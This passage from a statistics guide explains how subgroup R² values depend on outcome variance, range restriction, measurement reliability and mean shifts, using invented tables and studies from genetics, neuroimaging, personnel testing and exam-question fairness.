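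For a table of subgroups, each group's own mean and variance are usually the best choice. An R² of 0 then means, in every cell, that the model does no better than predicting the group's average for every member. Dividing by one shared variance can rank the groups differently, as the next section explains.

R² can be negative with any of these baselines. A least-squares regression cannot do worse than the mean on its own training data, because predicting the mean is one of the possible fits, but it can do worse on new data. Some researchers replace negative values with 0, which hides how bad the predictions were, and others switch to r², which cannot be negative.

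In cross-validation, evaluators divide the data into parts and test on each part in turn. They can then calculate a single R² from all the errors or calculate R² for each part and average the results. Hawinkel and colleagues call these methods pooling and averaging. Small groups practically require pooling. If a group's five members are spread over ten parts, at least half the parts contain none of them, and a part with only one has an outcome variance of 0 for the group, so R² is undefined there.

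A paper that reports "R² = 0.40 for women" without defining R² could have calculated it in many ways. One sentence can remove the ambiguity: "R² is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true scores, both calculated on the subgroup's test data, with the subgroup's own mean as the baseline."

### One cell from start to finish

The cell for women's wellbeing in the invented table shows the whole job.

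1. List the women in the test data who have both a prediction and a true score. There are 160. If any were missing one of the two, record how many.
2. Calculate the outcome variance of their true scores, 100, dividing by 160 as for the MSE. Many spreadsheet and statistics functions divide by one fewer, which hardly matters here but would change the R² of the five non-binary people from −0.68 to −0.34.
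3. Calculate the MSE, 60, and the RMSE, 7.7 points.
4. Calculate R² = 1 − 60/100 = 0.40.
5. Calculate the correlation, the spread ratio and the mean shift. Say that they are 0.65, 0.5 and 0. The three-part formula gives 0.4225 − 0.0225 − 0 = 0.40, which matches step 4. If the two results differ, there is a mistake somewhere, often a variance with the wrong divisor.
6. Plot the errors against the predictions. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, warn that a strong R² can coexist with a pattern in the errors, such as predictions that are too high in the middle of the scale and too low at both ends. The three-part formula would count such a curve as a weaker correlation and give no hint of its shape.
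7. Record R² together with the RMSE, the number of people, the three components and the sentence that defines the calculation.

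## How the spread of outcomes changes R²

R² is one minus a group's MSE divided by that group's outcome variance. Two groups can therefore differ in R² because their MSEs differ, because their outcome variances differ, or both. If only the variances differ, the model's squared errors are equally large on average in both groups.

### The same errors, two values of R²

Suppose a model predicts a score for people in groups A and B. In both groups, a person's actual score equals the prediction plus an error unrelated to the prediction, so actual scores rise by one point on average for each one-point rise in the prediction (a slope of 1). The errors have a variance of 36 in both groups. The predictions have a variance of 64 in group A but only 12 in group B, whose members are more alike. In each group, the variance of the actual scores is the sum of the prediction variance and the error variance.

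| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the predictions | 64 | 12 |
| Variance of the errors (MSE) | 36 | 36 |
| Outcome variance | 100 | 48 |
| RMSE | 6 | 6 |
| R² | 0.64 | 0.25 |

Predictions are typically off by 6 points in both groups. R² measures how much they improve on guessing the mean, and it is higher in group A because that guess is typically off by 10 points there, compared with about 7 in group B.

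A wider spread of outcomes lowers R² if the extra variance comes from things the model cannot predict, because that variance adds to the errors. If group B's errors had a variance of 88 instead of 36, its outcome variance would be 100, the same as group A's, and its R² would be 0.12.

Williams's notes, the source of the seven formulas for R², include several such comparisons between two populations. In one, a predictor has a slope of 3 in the first population and 2 in the second, and the error variance is 27 in both. R² is still higher in the second, 0.70 against 0.57, because the predictor's variance is four times as large there. If the variance were only 2.25 times as large, R² would be 0.57 in both populations and would not show the difference in slopes. Williams gives the example of education, which could raise men's incomes less than women's and still have a higher R² among men if men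 differed more in how much education they had.

### Women and men in the invented table

The interview model makes smaller errors about men's wellbeing than about women's, even though its R² is lower for men (0.25) than for women (0.40). The variances and errors behind those two values show that the first hasty conclusion in the opening section, that the model makes larger errors about men, was wrong.

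| Subgroup | People | Outcome variance | MSE | RMSE | R² | Shared-denominator R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 160 | 100 | 60 | 7.7 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Men | 133 | 64 | 48 | 6.9 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

The model's typical error is about 0.8 points smaller for men than for women. But men's wellbeing scores also vary less, with a standard deviation of 8 points against 10 for women, and this lowers men's R² by more than the smaller errors raise it.

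The last column divides both MSEs by 83.7, the average of the two outcome variances weighted by the number of people: (160 × 100 + 133 × 64) ÷ 293. Using this shared denominator reverses the ranking, as would any other shared value.

Which ranking matters depends on how the predictions will be used. Suppose a counselling service offers help to everyone whose predicted wellbeing is below 50. It makes the wrong decision about a person when the prediction is too many points off, so it should care about the RMSE, and by that measure the predictions for men are better.

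Now suppose the service is deciding whether to use the model or just assume that everyone is average for their group. The model cuts the typical error from 10 points to 7.7 for women and from 8 to 6.9 for men, so the reduction for men is less than half as large. R² calculated with each group's own variance reflects this difference, and by that measure women benefit more.

The same goes for selecting people within a group. If the service contacts the 20% of women with the lowest predictions, and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, those women's true scores will average about 9 points below the mean for women. For men, the average would be between 5 and 6 points below their mean if the correlation between their predicted and true scores is 0.50, the lowest that an R² of 0.25 allows. The model therefore makes smaller errors for men but is more useful for distinguishing among women. The original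 table could support a claim that the model is unfair to men only in the sense that they gain less from it, not that its errors for them are larger.

### The old quarrel over R²

Political scientists argued about this long before anyone reported machine learning results by subgroup. In a 1982 textbook, Christopher Achen called R² a "Mulligan Stew" because it mixes the strength of an effect, the closeness of the fit and the variance of the predictor. Kellermann (2005) recalls in *Fun with R2* that when he read this description to doctoral students at Harvard, they seemed anguished because they very much wanted to judge their models by R².

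In *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, King (1986) borrowed two plots from Achen in which the points lie equally close to the regression line. R² is 0.2 in one and 0.5 in the other because the predictor varies more in the second. If the lines are equally steep, the predictor's variance must be four times as large in the second plot. King saw nothing interesting in the spread of points around a line, and suggested that readers who only wanted a large R² use the outcome to predict itself, which gives an R² of 1. He advised reporting the estimated effects with their standard errors, and confidence intervals for any forecasts.

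In *The R-Squared*, Lewis-Beck and Skalaban (1991) answered critics of R². They began by admitting that it was out of fashion and quoted Achen's verdict that it "measures nothing of serious importance". They also quoted a 1977 textbook in which Hanushek and Jackson urged extreme caution in comparing R² between models estimated on different data.

King had already conceded that R² is a convenient way to compare two equations for the same outcome, and that for a single equation it measures the proportional reduction in error from a model with no predictors. But he couldn't see what that added to the study of politics.

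R² adds a good deal when the aim is to predict, and much of the case against it no longer applies. King and Achen wanted to estimate effects, such as how much a year of schooling changes the chance of voting, and an effect can be large, real and precisely estimated while R² is tiny. An evaluator of the interview model wants to know how far its predictions fall from the truth, which is the spread of points that King found uninteresting. It also makes sense to ask what proportion of the error the model removes compared with always guessing the average.

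The warning about different data still applies to a subgroup table, because each row is a different sample with its own spread of outcomes. Achen's two plots show why comparing R² down a column is therefore misleading. Comparing two models on the same people and the same criterion is safe, since both R² values have the same denominator and the model with the higher R² must have the smaller MSE.

Comparing criteria across a row is harder, because an RMSE of 7.7 wellbeing points and an RMSE in job-rating points have no common unit. That is why people turn to R². King objected to a similar practice with regression coefficients, in which researchers multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its predictor and divide it by that of the outcome, so that they can compare unlike variables. He argued that if there was no basis for comparison before standardising, there is none afterwards.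 Across two criteria, R² can legitimately be used only to compare how much the model improves on predicting the mean for each, not to judge whether an error on wellbeing is worse than an error on job ratings.

### Genetic scores: R² near zero, and smaller errors

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many DNA variants. Researchers usually judge such scores by R² within groups of different ancestry, and R² tends to be lower in groups that are genetically less similar to the people in the original study.

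Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, tested whether the errors of individual predictions follow the same pattern. They estimated the effects of DNA variants on 15 traits in 336,923 White British members of UK Biobank, a large health database, and used the estimates to predict the traits of 69,500 other members. They sorted these people by genetic distance from the original sample into 250 bins of 278. Within each bin they calculated the partial R² of the polygenic score, beyond age, sex and a few other variables. They also calculated the squared error of each person's prediction, after adjusting the trait for similar variables.

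For height, R² and the accuracy of individual predictions both fell with distance from the original sample. For three blood traits (triglyceride level, lymphocyte count and white blood cell count), R² was near zero far from the original sample, yet individual predictions were more accurate there than close to the sample.

When R² is near zero, the genetic score explains almost none of the variation in the trait, so the squared error can't be much smaller than the trait's variance after adjustment. If that error is still smaller among people distant from the original sample than among people close to it, the trait must vary less among the distant people. Their predictions are more accurate because of that smaller variance, not because of their DNA.

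Here the smaller error would mislead a doctor deciding whether to order the genetic test. R² correctly shows that the test adds nothing for these patients. But a doctor who wants to know how far off the prediction will be for a particular patient needs the error.

The spread of the predictor mattered too. Wang and colleagues trace much of the decline for height to DNA variants that differ less from person to person in the distant groups. The scores of those people are therefore more alike, and a predictor that varies less explains less, as in group B. (For the white cell traits, the estimated effects themselves stopped holding, which is a fault in the model and belongs to the next section.)

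Ancestry is only weakly related to the error of an individual prediction. Genetic distance explained about half a percent of the variation in squared error for height. For most of the 15 traits, an index of neighbourhood deprivation explained more of this variation than genetic distance did, but still at most about half a percent. For 11 of the traits, the average squared error rose steadily with deprivation.

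Unequal spread in outcomes does not always explain a gap in R². *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* (Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues, 2020) compared people within the White British part of UK Biobank. The variance explained by the scores was 1.15 times as high in women as in men for diastolic blood pressure, 1.4 times as high in the youngest quarter as in the oldest for body mass index, and twice as high in the poorest quarter as in the richest for years of schooling.

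Mostafavi and colleagues found that extra noise could not by itself explain the gaps in accuracy between groups. They tested the simplest explanation, that genetic variance was the same in every group while differences in people's circumstances added more noise in some groups than in others. If that were true, heritability (the genetic share of total variance) would fall as total variance rose. For all three traits, the estimated heritability instead stayed the same or rose. They suggested that the same DNA variants might have larger effects in some groups, but they found the cause difficult to determine. The same check works for a subgroup table: if the groups with lower R² do not have larger outcome variance, unequal noise cannot fully explain the gaps.

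### Brain scans: a higher correlation and a higher error

Which group a model predicts more accurately can also depend on the accuracy measure. In *Racialized Heteroscedasticity in Neuroimaging Features, Behavior Measures, and Neuroimaging-Based Predictive Models*, Fields, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of 3,892 White and 844 Black American children aged 9 and 10. (Heteroscedasticity means unequal variance.) Their models predicted 36 measures of thinking, personality and behaviour from the pattern of connections in each child's resting brain. Twenty were predictable, meaning that predicted and actual scores correlated above 0.1 and more strongly than expected by chance.

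The correlation was higher for Black children on 15 of the 20 measures, and the MSE was higher for them on 18. A researcher would conclude from the correlations alone that the models usually work better for Black children, and from the MSE alone that they nearly always work worse.

Much of this is because the correlations are small. The highest for all the children together was 0.26, which squares to 0.07, so even the best model could remove only about 7 percent of the outcome variance. When a model explains so little, its MSE nearly equals the outcome variance, and a group with more varied scores will have a higher MSE almost regardless of the model. Black children's scores did vary more. In a larger sample of about 9,000 children with behavioural data, their standard deviation was higher on 18 of the same 20 measures. On a rule-breaking scale it was 2.34 against 1.65, which makes the variance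 about twice as large.

Fields and colleagues attribute the wider spread to unequal exposure to things like stress and hardship, not to race as such, though they did not test that explanation. They used a simulation to test whether unequal variance could produce the conflicting results. They created two groups of 1,000 people with the same relationship between a predictor and an outcome, a slope of 0.5. In group 1, the predictor always had a variance of 1 and the outcome a variance of 3. In group 2, they raised the predictor's variance to as much as 2 and the outcome's to as much as 6, adding enough noise to the outcome to reach the chosen variance. They then fitted one regression to both groups together, measured its accuracy in each, and repeated this 100 times for every combination of variances.

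The expected results can be calculated by hand from these settings. The predictable variance in the outcome is 0.5² times the predictor's variance, and the rest is noise that the regression cannot reduce.

| | Predictor variance | Outcome variance | MSE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| Group 2, more varied predictor | 2 | 3 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| Group 2, more varied outcome | 1 | 6 | 5.75 | 0.20 |
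| Group 2, both doubled | 2 | 6 | 5.50 | 0.29 |
| Group 2, predictor doubled, outcome raised by half | 2 | 4.5 | 4.00 | 0.33 |

The bottom row shows a higher correlation together with a higher MSE, the pattern Fields and colleagues found in the children. When both variances double, the correlation stays the same and the MSE doubles, so reporting only correlations would hide the difference in MSE.

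Fields and colleagues conclude that unequal variance alone is enough to produce unequal performance. That is true in their simulation because they set the predictor's variance separately, so any further variance in the outcome had to be noise. The regression's errors for group 2 are larger in the last three rows of the table, and a person in that group would get a worse prediction. But groups A and B at the start of this section also had unequal outcome variances, and their errors were the same. A difference in outcome variance therefore isn't enough to tell whether the model errs more for one group, which requires the MSE.

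### When only the people selected have outcomes

Employers see job performance only for the people they hired, and universities see grades only for the students they admitted. If they selected these people partly by a test, the people selected have more similar scores on that test than the applicants did. Psychologists call this range restriction, and it lowers the correlation between test scores and performance even though the test is the same.

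Suppose group A consists of job applicants whose predicted scores follow a bell curve with a variance of 64. If an employer hires the 13 or 14 percent with the highest predictions, the variance of the predictions among those hired is about 12. The errors are as large as before, but R² drops from 0.64 to 0.25. Group B could simply be the members of group A who were hired.

Range restriction can also create a gap between groups. In *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings*, Roth, Le and colleagues (2014) repeat a 1979 calculation by Hunter, Schmidt and Hunter. It assumes that a test correlates 0.5 with job performance among both Black and White applicants, that Black applicants score one standard deviation lower on average, and that the employer hires everyone above a cutoff that 40 percent of White applicants pass.

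1. With bell-shaped scores, about 10 percent of Black applicants pass the same cutoff.
2. Those who pass are a thinner slice of their group. Among the people hired, the standard deviation of the test scores is about 56 percent of its original value for White employees and 41 percent for Black employees.
3. The correlation between test and performance is therefore 0.31 among White employees and 0.23 among Black employees.

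The two correlations give R² values of about 0.10 and 0.05, compared with 0.25 among applicants in either group. Someone with data only on employees would think the test is about half as informative for Black people.

Roth and colleagues confirmed the second step on real scores. Among applicants for professional jobs at a large federal agency, a cutoff that the top 40 percent passed reduced the standard deviation of scores to 15 percent of its original value for Black applicants and 26 percent for White applicants. They then simulated hiring with a test that worked equally well for both groups, and most of the resulting gaps in correlation were around 0.04 or 0.05.

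Those gaps are about as large as some that researchers had found in practice. In 2011 Berry, Clark and McClure combined decades of studies of cognitive tests. According to Roth and colleagues' summary, the average correlation between test scores and performance was 0.34 for White and 0.30 for Black people in education, 0.19 and 0.16 in civilian jobs, and 0.34 and 0.17 in the military. Roth and colleagues concluded that range restriction could account for the gaps in education and civilian jobs, but not the one in the military.

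Berry, Cullen and Meyer (2014), in *Racial/Ethnic Subgroup Differences in Cognitive Ability Test Range Restriction*, used hundreds of studies covering more than a million people to test whether range restriction explains the differences in correlations between groups. In college admissions and civilian employment, selection had narrowed the range of scores by about the same amount in every ethnic group. Only in the military was the range narrowed more for Black people than for White people, but this could not explain the gap in correlations. After correction for range restriction, the correlations for Black and Hispanic people were still 11 to 18 percent lower than for White people.

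The simulation and the data are compatible. Roth and colleagues assumed that the employer selects on the test alone, with one cutoff for everyone, which real employers and colleges seldom do. Berry, Barratt and colleagues (2014), in the *Journal of Occupational and Organizational Psychology*, examined a broader version of the same objection, that groups may differ in how widely performance varies relative to test scores. Using data on more than a million people, they found that such differences explained only a small part of the gaps in correlation.

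### Correcting for range restriction

If evaluators know how widely the test scores varied among the applicants, they can estimate what the correlation would have been had everyone been hired. When selection was on the test alone, the usual formula is

corrected r = rU ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

where r is the correlation among those selected and U is the applicants' standard deviation divided by that of the people selected. In the example from 1979, U is about 1.8 for White employees and 2.4 for Black employees, and the formula takes 0.31 and 0.23 back to 0.5, give or take rounding. The correction extrapolates. It assumes that the same straight line, with errors of the same size, would have held for people whom nobody hired.

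Each group needs its own U. Roth and colleagues learned from a well-known organisation that it used a single U for all groups when making its corrections. They tested this practice on simulated data in which the true correlation was 0.30 for everyone. With a separate U for each group, the formula recovered 0.30 for both. With one overall U, it gave 0.32 for White people and 0.25 for Black people, leaving a gap even though the true correlations were equal.

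Dahlke, Sackett and Kuncel (2019), in *Effects of Range Restriction and Criterion Contamination on Differential Validity*, applied separate corrections to the SAT, the American college admissions test, using records of 363,004 students at 107 institutions. The corrections accounted for high school grades as well as test scores. Students also choose different courses, so two students with the same grade average may have earned it in very different ways. Dahlke and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation within individual courses and used these results to estimate what it would have been if everyone had taken the same courses.

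| Correlation of SAT score with | First-year grades: observed | Corrected for range | Corrected for range and courses | Four-year grades: observed | Corrected for range | Corrected for range and courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White students | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Black students | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Hispanic students | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
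| Asian students | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Women | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Men | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The corrections changed the general level of the squared correlations far more than the gaps between groups. For first-year grades, the squared correlation for White students rose from 0.12 to 0.24, while the gap between White and Black students shrank from 0.04 to 0.01 and the gap between White and Hispanic students disappeared. For grades over four years, the gap between White and Black students was negligible before the corrections and 0.05 after both. The gaps between White and Asian students and between women and men widened on both criteria.

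Berry, Sackett and Sund (2013) made the same two kinds of correction in an earlier SAT study, *The Role of Range Restriction and Criterion Contamination in Assessing Differential Validity*, but the differences between ethnic groups grew, according to Dahlke and colleagues. The later study had many more students and schools, and its students entered college more recently, but Dahlke and colleagues could not say which of these changes mattered. Evaluators who find a gap among people already selected cannot assume that correcting for the selection will close it.

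Range restriction probably affects the job-rating column of the invented table. Everyone with a supervisor's rating has a job, so the R² of 0.09 for women describes only women who were hired. Suppose the standard deviation of the model's predictions is 60 percent as large among these women as among female applicants, and the women's R² equals their squared correlation. Under the formula, R² among female applicants would then be about 0.22, with the same RMSE. The evaluators can't make this estimate from the 300 people they have. They would need to run the model on the interviews of applicants, including those the employer turned down, and measure the spread of its predictions separately for women and men.

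## Finding out why a model predicts one group worse

If a model's RMSE is larger for one group than for another, the model makes larger errors for that group, and the lower R² is not just a result of outcomes that vary less. The next step is to find the cause, because different causes need different remedies. For example, more training data will not help if the group's questionnaire answers are unreliable, and a better questionnaire will not help if the group's predictions are all 5 points too low.

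### Five causes and the order to check them

It makes sense to start with the checks that cost least.

| Cause | What the results look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | The group's errors do not average zero, and R² is below the squared correlation | Subtract the mean true score from the mean prediction |
| Wrong slope | Predictions are too high at one end of the scale and too low at the other | Regress the group's true scores on its predictions; the slope should be 1 |
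| Noisier criterion | The errors are large but follow no pattern | Measure some people twice and see how well the two scores agree in each group |
| Missing predictors | The errors are large, follow no pattern, and stay large with more training data | Add a predictor and see whether the group's MSE falls |
| Too few training examples | The group's errors are much smaller in the training data than in the test data | Retrain with more of the group's members and see whether its test MSE falls |

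The first two checks need only the test data, and the three-part formula, R² = r² − (r − s)² − d², separates them. Suppose that for the men's wellbeing scores in the invented example the correlation is 0.55, the spread ratio is 0.44, and the model predicts 1.6 points too low on average, which is 0.2 standard deviations. The formula gives 0.3025 − 0.0121 − 0.04 = 0.25, the value in the table. Adding 1.6 points to every man's prediction would raise R² to 0.29, and also correcting the slope would raise it to 0.30. Correcting the women's slope would raise their R² from 0.40 to 0.42. Together, these corrections would narrow the gap only from 0.15 to 0.12, so most of it has some other cause.

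Evaluators have to estimate such corrections on one set of people and test them on another, or the improvement will look larger than it is. Adding 1.6 points for men also means using a person's gender to make the prediction, which American law generally prohibits when employers choose whom to hire (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*).

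Mean shifts can also begin partway along a continuous attribute such as age. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, describes a way to find them without choosing age bands first. One version of the method works like this:

1. Sort the test data by age and calculate each person's error.
2. Go through the list adding up how far each error lies from the average error. If age makes no difference, the running total stays near zero. If predictions become too high from age 50, the total drifts away from zero until it reaches the 50-year-olds and then returns.
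3. Divide the total by the standard deviation of the errors times the square root of the number of people. If its largest distance from zero exceeds 1.358, the result is significant at the 5 percent level, and the furthest point marks the age where the errors change.
4. Repeat the procedure with squared errors, after subtracting the mean error on each side of that age. This stops a mean shift from looking like larger scatter.

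Debelak's example is a program that marks essays. Step 2 detects whether it marks non-native speakers consistently too low, and step 4 detects whether it marks some of them accurately and others arbitrarily.

Larger scatter can come from any of the last three causes in the table. For models that sort people into classes, *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) similarly splits the difference in error between two groups into bias (the type of model is too rigid to fit both groups), variance (the model depends too much on which people happened to be in the training data) and noise (what even the best model would get wrong with the same predictors). Collecting more training examples from the worse-served group may reduce the variance, but it does not reduce the noise. If the noise differs between groups, no model can perform equally well for both unless it gets better information or makes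 worse predictions than it could.

Evaluators can retrain the model with a quarter, half and all of the group's training examples and plot the test MSE each time. If the MSE is still falling when all the examples are used, more data should help. If it has levelled off, they should look for a better predictor, a more flexible model or a cleaner criterion.

### How criterion reliability limits R²

A person who fills in the same wellbeing questionnaire on Tuesday and on Friday will probably get slightly different scores, even if nothing has changed. Criterion reliability is the share of the variance in a measured outcome that is real rather than this kind of noise. No model can predict the noise, so R² cannot exceed the reliability.

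Suppose the measured scores in two groups both have a variance of 100, of which 20 is noise in the first group and 50 in the second. A model that predicted everybody's real wellbeing exactly would still miss the measured scores because of the noise. Its MSE would be 20 in the first group and 50 in the second, and its R² would be 0.8 and 0.5. Someone who saw only the two R² values might wrongly conclude that the model predicted wellbeing less accurately in the second group.

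The same reasoning works for imperfect models. Noise adds the same amount to the MSE whatever the model predicts, so

R² for the measured scores = reliability × R² for the real scores

In the invented table, the model's R² for job ratings is 0.09 for women and 0.12 for men. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.45 for women and 0.60 for men, the model would predict real performance equally well for both, with an R² of 0.20. The evaluators could check this by having two supervisors rate the same people independently. Within each group, the correlation between the two ratings estimates the reliability of a single rating.

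Reliability also depends on how much people's true scores vary. If the noise in the wellbeing questionnaire has a variance of 15 for everyone, its reliability is 1 − 15/100 = 0.85 for women but 1 − 15/64 = 0.77 for men, whose scores vary less. Dividing the corrected R² values of 0.42 and 0.30 by these reliabilities gives about 0.50 and 0.40, so noise accounts for only a little of the gap.

Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, measured the effect by adding random noise to reliable scores and then predicting the noisy scores from brain scans. With the original scores, which had a reliability of about 0.9, R² was 0.23 for overall cognition and 0.19 for grip strength. When the added noise lowered reliability to about 0.6, R² fell to 0.12 and 0.10, below the values of about 0.15 and 0.12 that the formula would give.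 Training on the noisy scores probably also made the models worse, though part of the difference may come from how the researchers set the noise level.

Noise in the training scores can cancel out the advantage of a much larger sample. In the same study, a model trained on 652 people with slight noise added to their ages (reliability 0.81) had an R² of 0.15. A model trained on the full sample with noisier ages (reliability 0.49) had an R² of 0.14. Reliabilities that low are common. The median was 0.63 for 36 behavioural measures in one dataset and 0.54 for 17 measures in UK Biobank. Gell and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, but a group with less reliable scores would lose accuracy in the same way.

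Retesting people reveals random noise but not a criterion that is a poor stand-in for the real goal, like the health-care costs in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues.

### Brain scans of African American and White participants

Li, Bzdok and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity*, tried several of these checks on a real gap. They used two American datasets, one of 948 adults aged 22 to 37 and one of 5,351 children aged 9 to 11. White participants made up 76 percent of the adults and 56 percent of the children. The models predicted test scores and questionnaire answers from the pattern of connections in each person's resting brain. Roughly, a model predicted a new person's score by averaging the scores of people in the training data, giving more weight to those with similar brain patterns.

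African American and White participants also differed in ways that could affect accuracy, such as age and how much they moved in the scanner. Li and colleagues therefore paired African American participants with White participants who were similar in these respects and had similar scores on the behaviour being predicted. Among the adults, 28 of the 129 African Americans had no close match, which left 101 pairs. Those 28 were more often women and tended to be poorer and less educated than the rest, so the results are weaker evidence about people like them. The children formed between 192 and 301 pairs, depending on the measure.

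The researchers trained the models on people of all ethnic groups and tested them on held-out matched pairs. They repeated this with 40 random splits of the adults and 120 combinations of training and test data for the children. They measured accuracy with a shared-denominator R², based on the variance of the scores of all the matched participants in the training data, so a higher value always meant a smaller MSE.

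| Dataset | Measures compared | Smaller errors for White participants | Smaller errors for African American participants | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 51 | 42 | 0 | 9 |
| Children | 36 | 20 | 5 | 11 |

These counts already include a correction for the number of comparisons. A different type of model gave similar results, with 44 measures favouring White adults and none favouring African American adults. Among the children, 23 measures favoured White participants and 1 favoured African Americans.

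These counts are of limited use because the models could barely predict most of the measures. Only 6 of the 51 adult measures and 10 of the 36 child measures passed the test for predictability with a correlation above 0.15. White participants had smaller errors on 5 of those 6 adult measures and 4 of the 10 child measures, while African American children had smaller errors on 1 of the 10. For the other measures, the models' predictions were close to an average, so the errors largely reflected how varied each group's scores were. The 42 measures are good evidence that errors were larger for African American adults, but weaker evidence that brain scans contain less information about them.

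Li and colleagues also calculated correlations, which were sometimes higher for African Americans when R² was higher for White participants. R² and correlation disagreed for 13 adult measures and 5 child measures. For 6 of the 13 and 3 of the 5, the mean shift, which does not affect a correlation, was larger for African Americans. A wider spread of scores can cause the same disagreement, as it did in a simulation by Fields and colleagues.

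The mean shifts could do harm if anyone acted on the predictions. The models tended to overestimate social problems, rule-breaking and aggression in African American children, and did so more than for White children. A clinic that used the predictions to help diagnose disorders would produce more false alarms for African American children.

Most of the training data came from White participants, so a shortage of African American training examples was an obvious possible cause. Li and colleagues tested this in the children's dataset by training three more models: one on African Americans only, one on the same number of White children, and one on equal numbers of both.

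| Training data | Smaller errors for White children | Smaller errors for African American children | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White children only | 25 | 1 | 10 |
| Equal numbers of both | 22 | 5 | 9 |
| African American children only | 18 | 8 | 10 |

The make-up of the training data clearly affected the gap but did not account for all of it. Even a model trained only on data from African American children had smaller errors for White children on half of the measures. These counts are crude, though, because a measure moves to the last column as soon as its gap stops being statistically significant, even if the gap has hardly shrunk.

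Li and colleagues also found that the models learned different patterns from the two groups. For two memory tests, models trained on White children predicted better scores from stronger connections between a visual and a limbic brain network, but models trained on African American children predicted worse scores from them. If such differences are real, a single model for both groups will have the wrong slope for at least one of them.

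The difference in accuracy may also have other causes. The standard templates for aligning brain scans are based mostly on scans of White people, as is the map this study used to divide the brain into regions. The behavioural tests may also measure something slightly different in each group. Retraining the model on the same scans and scores cannot fix these problems.

### Predicting which test questions favour a group

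Education researchers check exam questions for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when students of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) trained language models to predict the amount of DIF from a question's wording, using 42,180 English and mathematics questions from American school exams. The test data consist of questions instead of people, and each row of the table compares two groups of students.

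| Groups compared | Questions | Standard deviation of DIF | Average standard error of DIF | Implied reliability | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female and male | 42,176 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Asian and White | 34,515 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Hispanic and White | 41,695 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Lower and higher social and economic status | 42,175 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
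| Black and White | 32,617 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| With and without disabilities | 35,049 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| English learners and others | 27,089 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Native American and White | 4,682 | 0.40 | 0.47 | none | 0.04 |

Maeda and Lu suggest three reasons for the differences in R². Some pairs of groups had fewer questions and fewer students per question. DIF varied more for some pairs, which should make it easier to predict. The wording of a question may also reveal less about its DIF for some pairs.

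The comparison of Hispanic and White students helps separate these reasons. It had almost as many questions as the female and male comparison, similar numbers of students (about 1,000 from each group per question, compared with 1,300) and nearly the same spread of DIF, but its R² was only half as high. Maeda and Lu take this as a sign that the third reason matters.

Measurement noise may also explain why a model predicts one group worse, because DIF is estimated from a limited number of students. The "implied reliability" in the table is a rough estimate, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the squared standard error to the variance of DIF. Dividing R² by this reliability gives 0.44 for the female and male comparison and 0.27 for the Hispanic and White one, so noise explains only a small part of that gap. But noise could explain why R² was lower for the Black and White comparison than for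 the Hispanic and White one, since dividing by reliability gives 0.28 and 0.27. For Native American students, the standard error is larger than the standard deviation of DIF, which suggests that nearly all the variation was noise and no model could have predicted it well.

The R² of 0.08 for English learners is the most puzzling result, because DIF varied most for this group and had the highest reliability. A missing predictor may explain this. Maeda and Lu left out the reading and listening passages, which were too long for the models, and this omission affected 37 percent of the questions. A hard passage might well matter more to English learners than the wording of the question. Gender differences partly followed the type of question, since words that favoured girls, such as "summarize", tended to appear in writing questions.

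Maeda and Lu calculated these R² values by fitting a new regression of the true values on the models' outputs in the test data. This regression corrects any mean shift or wrong slope, so the R² values cannot show either fault and are closer to squared correlations.

### Predictive bias: when the same prediction means different things

Psychologists have looked for unfairness in admission and hiring tests since the 1960s. They usually check whether people with the same test score go on to perform equally well, whatever their group, rather than whether R² is equal across groups. A test has predictive bias if the regression line that predicts performance from the score differs between groups.

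The standard check dates from a 1968 study of three colleges by T. Anne Cleary. Zhang and colleagues show how to apply it to a machine learning model, by putting the model's prediction where the test score used to go:

true score = b₀ + b₁ × prediction + b₂ × group + b₃ × prediction × group

Here "group" is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The two groups' regression lines have different intercepts if b₂ is not zero and different slopes if b₃ is not zero.

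Two groups can have the same R² even though the model consistently underestimates one group's scores. Suppose the true scores in groups C and D both have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction | 50 | 45 |
| Squared correlation | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| MSE from scatter | 64 | 39 |
| MSE from mean shift | 0 | 25 |
| Total MSE | 64 | 64 |
| R² | 0.36 | 0.36 |
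| Share of people predicted above 50 | 50% | 26% |

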